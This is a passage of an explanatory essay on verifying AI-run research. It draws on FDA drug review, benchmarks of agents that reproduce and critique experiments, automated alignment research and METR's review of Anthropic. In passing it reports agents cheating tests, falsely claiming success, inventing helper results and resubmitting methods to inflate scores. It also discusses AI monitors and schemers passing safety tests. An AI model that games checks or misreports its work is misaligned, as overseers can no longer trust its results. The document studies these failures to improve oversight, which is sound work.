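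Companies pay for much of the work through user fees. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data. According to an FDA notice, application fees are set to provide 20% of the programme's fee revenue, and annual fees on drugs already on the market provide the rest. The programme therefore collects about $23 million for each full-price application, five times the application fee. That money also pays for other work, such as advice on protocols, so it isn't the cost of one statistical review.

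The FDA has lost many people since 2025. Inside Health Policy (2025) reported that staff numbers at its drug and biologics centres had fallen significantly that year, with few new hires. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after layoffs and early retirements. The 2020 figure for the statistics office may therefore be too high now. Gardner (2026) reports in *The week in charts* that turnover among the agency's leaders has been unprecedented.

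The FDA has also adopted AI. Its language model, Elsa, helps staff write and summarise reports, and at least 70% of them used it by December 2025, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). That month the agency also gave all employees access to AI agents for tasks such as reviewing drugs before approval. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews* reports that an FDA spokesperson called the agents "exploratory" and said they don't make regulatory decisions. But a summary can influence a decision by directing a reviewer's attention, much as an AI-written code review did in the experiment with professional developers. The agency could plant errors in old applications to test whether Elsa makes reviewers better or worse at finding them.

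### Which features would transfer?

**Advance plans** are the easiest part of drug trial review to apply to AI-run experiments. An agent can write a plan in seconds, and a program can lock the file. The CLASS reviewers could tell that the published analysis differed from the planned one only because they had the protocol. But an agent might run an experiment in an hour and then write a "plan" that matches the result, whereas a drug company can't secretly treat 8,000 patients before it registers a trial. Someone else therefore has to hold back the data for the final test until the agent has submitted its plan.

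**Access to raw data** could be even more useful for checking AI-run experiments than it is for drug trials. FDA statisticians can reanalyse a trial but can't repeat it, while a checker with the code and enough computing power can often rerun a whole machine learning experiment. But AI-run experiments lack a standard format for their records. In the DiscoveryAgent study, auditors did worse when a system's records were less orderly, so laboratories would probably benefit from agreeing on how agents should store raw outputs, processed results and the links between them.

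**Independence** is harder to copy. The FDA's statisticians don't work for the sponsor. According to FDA's *SMG 1268.3* (2022), they belong to a separate office that provides "independent and collaborative" reviews. Even so, industry fees pay for much of the agency's drug programme. In an AI company, the checker usually has the same employer as the people who want the result, and an AI checker may share the research agent's mistakes. A laboratory could at least have checkers report to someone outside the project, and it could keep their written objections with the result. Outsiders could read Massie's objections even though they did not prevent the approval.

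**The power to refuse** depends on law. Anyone can post a machine learning paper online, so an outside reviewer can't keep a bad result from circulating. But a company can require a checker's approval before any result affects an important decision. Chen's gates already combine a plan with a way to refuse, though they mainly check that evidence exists.

Drug review differs most from checking AI-run experiments in volume and speed. At the FDA's 2019 pace of about 350 applications a year, the 936 studies that agents wrote in twelve weeks would take more than two and a half years to review. This comparison overstates the gap, because a drug application is far larger than most of those studies. But even for one result, a ten-month review would be too slow if the developer replaced the model before the review ended.

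Endpoints are a problem too. Doctors broadly agree that bleeding ulcers are bad, and drug trials can count them. A benchmark score is more like amyloid plaque in Alzheimer's trials, because it is easy to measure but may not predict the outcome people care about. A reviewer can confirm that the score rose without knowing whether the model has become more useful.

But drug companies also run many cheap exploratory experiments, and no regulator reviews each one. The FDA focuses on the few trials that support an application. A laboratory could likewise review only its confirmatory experiments, before anyone relies on the results.

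### Which AI results deserve a full review?

A simple calculation helps to decide. Let p be the chance that a result is wrong, d the chance that the review catches the error, L the loss if people act on a wrong result, and C the cost of the review. If catching the error prevents the whole loss, and false alarms cost nothing, the review is worth doing when:

p × d × L > C

Suppose that p is 20% and d is 70%. A reproduction that costs $8,900, the median in SAI's project on ICML papers, is then worth doing if a wrong result would cost more than about $64,000. A $23 million review is worth doing if a wrong result would cost more than about $164 million. A wrong result in most exploratory runs would cost far less than $64,000, but one that determines how a company trains its next large model could cost more than $164 million.

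By this calculation, results that many people will build on are worth reviewing. The low baseline caused by the DeepSpeed bug would have been a good candidate, because several papers compared their methods with it. Results that affect medical treatment also deserve review, as do claims that a safeguard works, because the loss could be large and hard to reverse if such a claim is wrong.

Most calls for an "FDA for AI" concern whether a company may release a model, not whether a particular experiment is right. The European pilot suggests a more practical way to check experiments. Its interim report recommends simple standard analyses for every application and deeper ones for complex or disputed cases. Similarly, a laboratory could use a program to do basic sanity checks on every experiment its agents run. A statistician would then review only those that would change an important decision, plus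 a random sample of the rest to find out what the program misses.

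## Whether checking will be automated soon after running experiments

Saving the important cases for a statistician makes sense only while statisticians judge them better than machines do. The claim that checking is becoming the central human research skill relies on the same assumption. It has four premises: experiments are becoming cheap to run, their results are often wrong in ways that matter, people catch faults that machines miss, and machines will not soon check as well as people.

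There is already good evidence that experiments are taking less human time and that many results are wrong. Anthropic writes that carrying out research "now costs almost nothing in human time", although it still uses computing power. Of the 135 agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown*, 114 failed an integrity check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work keeps falling while the cost of checking it rises, because feedback is slow and experts are scarce. But the rising cost is for human checking, so the argument is much weaker if machines can check the work instead.

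Even if all four premises are true, another skill might matter more. *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay by Iyer and a fellow research assistant, argues that the main bottleneck is "research taste", the sense of which questions are worth asking.

The premise that people catch faults machines miss also matters less as machines improve. If a machine finds 95 of 100 faults and a person catches a quarter of the remaining five, the person finds only one or two more. The claim therefore depends mostly on how soon machines get that good.

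### Is checking easier than producing?

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take half an hour to solve and a minute to verify. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating agents, argues that disproving a stated claim or finding a missing citation likewise takes less open-ended work than writing a research report. The system's checkers look for counterexamples, consult independent sources and check details such as dates and formulas. They don't redo the whole task, because that could introduce new errors, and they work without the main agent's earlier reasoning so that they don't adopt its assumptions.

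*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different tasks. Testing a particular suspicion is usually easy. For example, a few lines of code can show whether any patient in the X-ray experiment appears in both the training and test sets. Establishing that nothing is wrong is much harder, because any step might contain a fault and, unlike in sudoku, no short list of rules covers every possibility. Reconstructing someone's logic is also slow mainly for people, since a model can read 200 lines in seconds. This difficulty is therefore a better argument that human checking will stay slow than that machines can't check.

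Another reason to expect early automation is that planted errors can train both people and models. A developer can reward a model for finding each fault without paying an expert to grade every attempt. But like a human trainee, the model practises only on faults that somebody thought to plant. In Litvak's test, the planted errors that every system missed were all omissions. Finding a fault is also different from judging how much it matters. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), only one of seven planted errors, made-up data, substantially lowered the AI graders' marks.

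### How agents learned to reproduce papers

Recent progress has been fastest in reproducing published results, where the best scores on CORE-Bench rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. In this benchmark, an agent answers questions by running a paper's code. In the hardest version, the only instructions the agent gets are in the project's README file.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard agent software and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. People then checked the remaining failures by hand and found eight correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and one task that was impossible because its data was no longer on the web. Correcting for these raised the score to 95%.

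*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with the benchmark, including errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. For example, an agent could sometimes read the answer from a saved results file without running anything. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent still scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. Two agents also scored 100% on 19 tasks drawn mostly from fields the original set didn't cover.

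The researchers then tested whether agents help with papers outside the benchmark. Five of the researchers made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, half with an agent and half without AI. The attempts without AI took 2.1 times as long, and the agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 attempts. These papers had no independently verified answers, so the study measured speed but not accuracy.

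Reproduction is only one part of checking, and CORE-Bench tests an easy form of it. The code ran in less than 45 minutes, and the benchmark's creators had already confirmed that the results could be reproduced, so agents never had to discover that a paper was wrong. Agents were also poor judges of their own work. In repeated trials, five of them passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance.

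The benchmark's automatic grader rejected some sound work and accepted some shortcuts. Language models helped search the agents' logs for these errors, but people decided what counted as a real reproduction.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. Its staff looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

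Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real.

But the comparison favours the models, because the test uses only moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. To see how much this matters, suppose that every decision is of one kind or the other, and that both results apply to Mythos Preview. If a share f of decisions are detours, the model wins overall at a rate of:

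0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

This is above 50% only if f is greater than 0.68, so the model would beat researchers overall only if they went astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions.

Anthropic ran the second set to test whether the judge was biased. The low score shows that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever a Claude model suggested, but the judge may still share some of the other models' blind spots. The results suggest that once somebody notices a project is going badly, a model can offer a useful second opinion.

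### When a simulator lacks real physics

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tests whether agents can recognise that a trusted tool gives wrong answers, which is closer to checking. Agents are asked to measure the thermal properties of a plate of unknown material, including its conductivity, or how easily heat flows through it. The agent gets the readings from one heating experiment and can design up to four more. It uses a simulator to find the conductivity that best reproduces the readings, then reports each property with a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

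In some tasks, the simulator leaves out physics that affects the plate, such as a glued joint or conductivity that changes with temperature. The simulator can still match the readings well. In one example with a hidden joint, the fit looked almost perfect, but the estimated conductivity was 12% too low. The researchers know the exact answers because the "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation.

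Nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times. When the simulator lacked physics, the ranges they reported should still have contained the true value about 95% of the time. At default settings, the ranges contained it 99% of the time for Claude Fable 5.2, 94% for GPT-6 Astra, 62% for Claude Opus 5.5, and between 20% and 56% for the other six.

Fable 5.2 and Astra succeeded by designing experiments in which the physics missing from the simulator hardly mattered, not by giving wide ranges. In one task, the conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator treated it as constant. Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly every time and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added some experiments with gentler heating and reported the true value, 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

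Naming the missing physics did not ensure that a model's range contained the true value. Opus 5.5 named it in 35% of runs, and in those runs its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time. Astra's ranges did so 82% of the time when it hadn't named the cause. Telling three of the weaker Claude models to widen their ranges had no effect. Describing Astra's strategy to these three models moved their estimates closer to the true value, but their ranges also narrowed and still often missed it.

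Extra reasoning helped much more. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 gave ranges that contained the true value 97% of the time, at about eleven times the cost. The older and open-weight models tested at higher settings did not measurably improve.

In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes the result as a sign that the most powerful models now have an "appropriate autonomous skepticism". Clark co-wrote Anthropic's essay, so this is not a neutral view. The benchmark is still good evidence that machines can do more than follow a checklist, but the flaws are classic pitfalls of a standard measurement, and the agents could test their suspicions with new experiments. The comparison includes no human experts, so it doesn't show whether the best models are better at this than people.

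### Finding a fault without fixing it

A study by Kirgis and colleagues counts against checking being automated soon. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers. They call these tests shadow evaluations, because the agent shadows the original study. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives cases unlike those it learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days, and the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers.

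The agents had received plenty of criticism before then. Each could send drafts to three outside AI review tools and to a separate reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

The reviewing agent also raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. One expert complained that the traits in the personas study "appear hand-picked". The reviewing agent had used the same word and called the choice "the friendliest possible case". The other expert objected that the research agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that none could work. The reviewing agent had pointed out that a null result on six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish this.

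The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with better data or a different approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

Part of the problem was that the reviews listed the decisive flaws alongside many minor ones without making clear which mattered most, and the agents gave them similar weight. The reviewing agent was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts thought were far from acceptable. Both agents relied too much on the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. When the researchers repeated the tables study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the reviews again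 recommended rejection and the agent again produced a weak negative result.

Finding a fault and acting on it are therefore separate abilities. Likewise, Opus 5.5 named the missing physics but still reported the wrong value, and the agents in Epoch AI's test did reruns they knew would inflate the results. But this is a stronger reason for people to decide what happens after a review than for them to do the reviewing, because a person could have read the same list of objections and told the agent to start again.

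The study can't show how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. One automated check worked well. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helper agents, and it caught all five cases the researchers found in which a helper had invented or misreported a result.

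### Decisions that senior researchers corrected

*SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that people catch what machines miss. Over six months, senior researchers supervised agents on 26 projects and repeatedly overruled them. The team turned 248 of these corrections into test cases. In each, a model reads the project's files from just before the correction and chooses between the agent's plan and the corrected plan.

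In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming problems, and the agent proposed switching to a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one. A later audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, so switching models would not have fixed the problem. Claude Opus 5 chose the agent's plan because it accepted an unverified note in the project files that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring problem.

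GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the five models, with 63.5% at one of its higher reasoning settings. The other four, at medium effort, all scored below 50%, which means that more often than not they preferred the plan that the researcher had rejected. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who were new to the projects scored 73.4%. They could use an AI assistant, so this is a score for people and AI together.

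At medium effort, the models averaged 55.8% when they saw only the two plans, but 39.2% with the project files. Queen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a full record greatly helped an auditor find false claims. The results may differ because the files in *SciΠvot* also contained the original agent's mistaken explanations. Human and machine checkers may therefore do better if they look at the code and raw results before reading the agent's notes.

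Asking the models to reconsider didn't reliably help. In a first review, the five models together corrected 422 wrong answers and made 302 correct ones wrong. In a second review, they corrected 264 and made 305 wrong.

The selection of these cases favours people, just as the selection of Anthropic's 129 moments favours models. Sun and colleagues used only decisions where a person had overruled the agent, so a reviewer who always rejected the agent's plan would score 100%. The test therefore can't measure false alarms. They also kept only cases where the models' answers varied, which excluded most of the cases that every model found easy. Neither test shows whether people or models make better decisions on a typical day of research.

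### Why proofs are easier to check than experiments

In mathematics, a computer can already verify an argument completely. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, point out that this still leaves open whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Lean gives the greatest lower bound of an empty set the value zero, so a quantity that doesn't exist can look well defined. In another example, the translation turned "odd" into "prime", and Lean accepted the altered statement as valid code. The paper cites a proof by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation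 into Lean is faithful. A mathematician can at least say which meaning they intended, though people wouldn't necessarily spot more mismatches than an AI.

Once someone has settled the statement of a theorem, a computer can do the rest of the checking, but an experiment never reaches that point. Suppose somebody proved that the X-ray program keeps each patient's images together, trains the model as described and calculates the accuracy correctly. The proof would rule out many silent bugs, but it couldn't show that the doctors' diagnoses were right, that the 1,000 test images resemble those from other hospitals, or that accuracy is the right measure when a missed case of pneumonia does more harm than a false alarm.

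Software tests have the same limitation. Ding and colleagues note that tests certify that code behaves as the test requires, while research needs the code to support a scientific claim. Eigner and colleagues say their tools can't cover empirical claims that need validation against data. Rapid progress in machine-checked mathematics is therefore weak evidence that machines will soon be able to check experiments.

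### Three layers of checking

How soon machines will check experiments as well as people do depends on whether the checking is mechanical, methodological or interpretive. Mechanical checking means rerunning the code and comparing the report with the record. Methodological checking is about the design of the experiment, and interpretive checking is about what the result means.

| Layer | Question about the X-ray experiment | Automation in late 2026 |
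|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Did the model really get 912 images right? | Mostly automated if the run record is complete |
| Methodological | Was the baseline well tuned, and was the test large enough? | Partly automated and improving quickly |
| Interpretive | Is a gain of 1.2 points worth having? | Mostly left to people |

Machines are most clearly catching up on mechanical checks. Agents can reproduce most small studies, and the auditor that Queen and colleagues tested found nearly all the altered claims when it had an orderly record. The current models in Weston and colleagues' study also handled procedural faults well, such as running the simulator at too coarse a resolution. People still have to make sure the record exists and settle disputed findings. They also have to decide which results to recheck, because an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide.

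**Methodological checks** are harder to classify. A model can list sensible objections to a design, as the reviewing agents did in the shadow evaluations, but it is less reliable at ranking them or questioning an assumption everyone has accepted. In the *SciΠvot* cases, Astra chose correctly 72.2% of the time when the problem was a suspicious result, but only 56.1% when it was poor planning and 54.9% when the agent had drifted from the research question.

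The human lead in this layer could disappear within a few years. Developers can plant leaks and badly tuned baselines to train models to find them, and the best models are already far ahead of the rest on the simulator benchmark. Sun and colleagues also propose training models on their pairs of rejected and corrected plans. The main reason for doubt is that nobody has shown that skill at finding planted or familiar faults carries over to natural ones.

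Interpretive checks are the hardest to turn into training data, because experts often disagree about the answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists judging the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. Developers could instead wait to see which results hold up. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study that did something similar with research ideas and found that AI ideas lost more of their appeal than human ones after they were carried out. But such feedback is slow and expensive.

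Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. That is possible, but an increase from 51% to 64% on moments when people had gone wrong is weak evidence for it. Some interpretive questions also require value judgments as well as predictions. Even if a model could predict exactly how many cases of pneumonia a new method would catch and how many healthy patients it would worry, a hospital would still have to decide whether catching those cases justified worrying those patients.

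## What scarce human scrutiny means for oversight of automated research

As long as some checks need human judgement, the number of skilled checkers limits how many results anyone can verify. Suppose a laboratory's agents run 400 experiments a week, 80 of which are seriously flawed, and its reviewers have time to check 30. If they pick at random, about six of the 30 will be flawed. If they recognise 60% of those, they will catch about four of the week's flawed experiments and miss about 76.

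The share of flawed experiments that they catch is:

(experiments checked / experiments run) × detection rate = (30/400) × 0.6 = 4.5%

This share does not depend on how many experiments are flawed, so more reliable agents would reduce the number of flaws that get through but not the proportion. If the agents double their output and the reviewers check the same number of experiments, the share falls to about 2%.

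### Choosing what to check

Reviewers can catch more flawed experiments by starting with the ones that look suspicious. Suppose a language model reads every run record and flags 60 of the 80 flawed experiments, along with 40 sound ones. If the reviewers check 30 of these 100, about 18 will be flawed and they will catch 11, three times as many as before. But they will never look at the 20 flawed experiments that the model missed. If the model always misses the same kind of flaw, that flaw can recur every week without anyone noticing.

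Checking a small random sample of unflagged experiments should show the reviewers what the model tends to overlook. If they spend five of their 30 checks this way, they will catch about nine flaws a week instead of 11, but over a year they will find around ten that the model missed. Flaws that neither the model nor the reviewers can recognise will still go undetected.

Sorting by stakes concentrates review on the experiments that matter most. Suppose 40 of the 400 experiments could affect an important decision, such as whether to release a model, and eight of those 40 are flawed. Reviewers who check 30 of the 40 still catch only about four flaws, but those are almost half of the flaws that could affect an important decision. Nobody checks the other 360 experiments, 72 of which are flawed. The laboratory may also misjudge the stakes, because a routine baseline run becomes important once later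 experiments reuse its score.

For the most important experiments, reviewers' skill can matter more than their time. Suppose the model flags six of the eight flawed high-stakes experiments and four sound ones. Reviewers who check those ten and 20 others catch 4.4 flaws on average. If they instead check those ten and only five others, with two people working separately on each experiment, they catch 5.3 on average, because the chance that at least one of the two finds a given flaw is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. This assumes the two people's misses are unrelated.

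### How sound checks can still give false assurance

These calculations assume that a reviewer has a fair chance of recognising a flawed experiment when they look at it, and that sound experiments add up to a sound conclusion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, question both assumptions in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Their subject is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. A leading proposal is to have each generation of AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this could lead people to deploy a dangerous system by mistake, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

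The argument starts from the premise that the research must estimate the chance that the new system is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.

Bowkis and colleagues next argue that producing this estimate involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system a real opportunity to cause serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much a good score reveals about behaviour in the real world. The paper cites 19th-century physicists' belief in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, as evidence that experts can get such judgements wrong for a long time. Experiments eventually helped to correct that mistake, but in alignment research the correction might come only after the system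 is deployed.

People make these errors too, so the argument also depends on agents' errors being harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think they are. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents with the same training tend to make the same errors. Agents can produce so much work that reviewers may rush. Finally, a safety argument for a very capable system might rely on ideas that people can't follow.

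The least certain step is the claim that people find agents' research errors harder to spot than human ones, which nobody seems to have measured. The paper notes that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But testers caught these cases, so the figures show that agents misreport hard tasks, not that people can't tell.

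The last step doesn't depend on any single result being wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a system isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To see why the shared theory matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has a 50% chance of being a schemer before any tests, and that each paper describes a test that a safe system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes lower the chance that the system is scheming to about 0.1%.

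Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. After ten passes, the chance that the system is scheming is:

(0.1 + 0.9/1,024) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9/1,024) ≈ 0.09

That is more than 90 times higher, and another 90 papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it. Reviewers could check all ten papers, correctly find nothing wrong with any of them, and still approve a false conclusion. Hiring more people to check individual papers wouldn't help unless someone also asked what the papers had in common.

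### Is alignment research unusually hard to check?

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision and found that verifying the agents' ideas took much less time than coming up with them. If that holds widely, a few people could supervise a great deal of research. But their study scored results against hidden correct answers, and the agents still found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with work where no such answers exist.

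In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that many fields besides alignment research need ways to evaluate AI's work, including the research that makes AI more capable. He expects the difficulty of evaluating that work to slow those fields too, and people to put a lot of effort into solving the problem because a solution would be worth a lot of money.

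Carlsmith gives three reasons why this is only partly reassuring. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm, so methods that are good enough there might not be good enough for alignment. The solutions could also arrive too late if companies automate AI development well before the rest of science. Finally, reviewers often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and such evidence is harder to get about an AI.

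Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues, largely because he thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, where people check ideas mainly by thinking about them. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest. Bowkis and colleagues would object that even a well-run experiment leaves researchers with a difficult judgement about what its result implies for a more powerful system. The disagreement depends on whether researchers can discover that such a judgement was wrong before it does harm.

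### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

An Anthropic study from August 2026 shows where that judgement is needed. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried to improve the model's scores on several benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (exploiting loopholes in a goal) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

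The agents proposed 1,601 methods. At 30 experiments a week, reviewers would need about a year to check them all. The researchers therefore made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training, and locked the paper so that the agent couldn't change its explanation after seeing the result. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected any method whose code didn't match its paper. A person could then concentrate on the few methods that scored best.

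After the runs, another monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor was the same model as the agents and may miss the same things. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. It warns that this might not be true of future models.

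The winning methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is good evidence that they did more than exploit quirks of the original tests. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

People chose the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study, so it still depends on human judgement about what to measure, although the researchers write that it avoids the main danger described by the AI Security Institute because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They rejected methods that made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but a method could have damaged some other ability without anyone noticing. They also didn't test whether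 the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some dangerous behaviours are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Rereading the 1,601 short papers would not resolve these problems, so experts' scarce time may be better spent on the choice of tests than on individual methods.

### What METR could establish at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can check a company's judgement about its own research, but they need access to its evidence. METR made an unusually thorough attempt in its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment.

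They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Access to private documents let METR check the company's public claims. In its August risk report, the company had estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees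 with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can also reject an argument without producing a better estimate. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

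The weakness of the November assessment is that outsiders can't check it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that something is missing. But METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

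Deeper access may lead to more redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. But those reviewers had much less evidence to disclose, and two reviews are too few to establish a pattern.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that relying on this is a problem because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. Cotra adds that researchers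 can't develop such standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine.

A UK parliamentary committee has asked to see the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the unredacted report in a letter of 4 December and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access would let a second group test METR's reasoning without giving the information to competitors, though the committee would need expert help to use it.

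### Getting more from a few checkers

A laboratory can run fewer experiments, hire more reviewers or make each check more effective. The table applies these changes to the example of 400 experiments a week, where reviewers check a random sample. It assumes that complete run records would let reviewers check 50% more experiments and raise their detection rate from 60% to 80%.

| Change | Experiments checked | Share of flawed experiments caught | Flawed experiments missed |
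|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 400 | 4.5% | 76 |
| Half as many experiments | 30 of 200 | 9% | 36 |
| Twice as many checkers | 60 of 400 | 9% | 73 |
| Complete run records | 45 of 400 | 9% | 73 |
| All three | 90 of 200 | 36% | 26 |

**Running fewer experiments** leaves far fewer flaws undetected than either of the other changes alone, but the laboratory also gives up half of its sound results. That would be a serious loss in work like the August study, where the agents found good methods by trying hundreds. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent periodically condenses a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people can check properly. They would score each condensed set by how well another agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. A high score would show that the set was faithful to those conclusions, including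 any that were mistaken.

Keeping complete run records is probably the easiest improvement, because an agent can save its code, logs and data automatically. These records also help machine checkers, as the DiscoveryAgent test showed. A laboratory could refuse to count results without them.

Specialist checkers cost more. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour check would cost $1,200, and checking all 400 experiments would cost $480,000 a week, or about $25 million a year. A leading AI company could afford that, but few university groups could. Finding 80 people with the necessary skill would be harder than paying them, especially if new researchers stop learning it.

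Slowing the release of results can help if someone uses the time to check them. If the laboratory released only results that had passed a check, and the reviewers raised no false alarms, it would release about 24 sound experiments and two flawed ones each week. About 9% of released results would be flawed instead of 20%, but the laboratory would hold back 370 experiments a week. This policy makes sense for results that feed into major decisions but would be far too slow for everything else. White's letter mentions a related proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal speed limit on AI improving itself, to keep people involved. Such a limit would give checkers more time, but it wouldn't give them access to the evidence or make them better at judging it.

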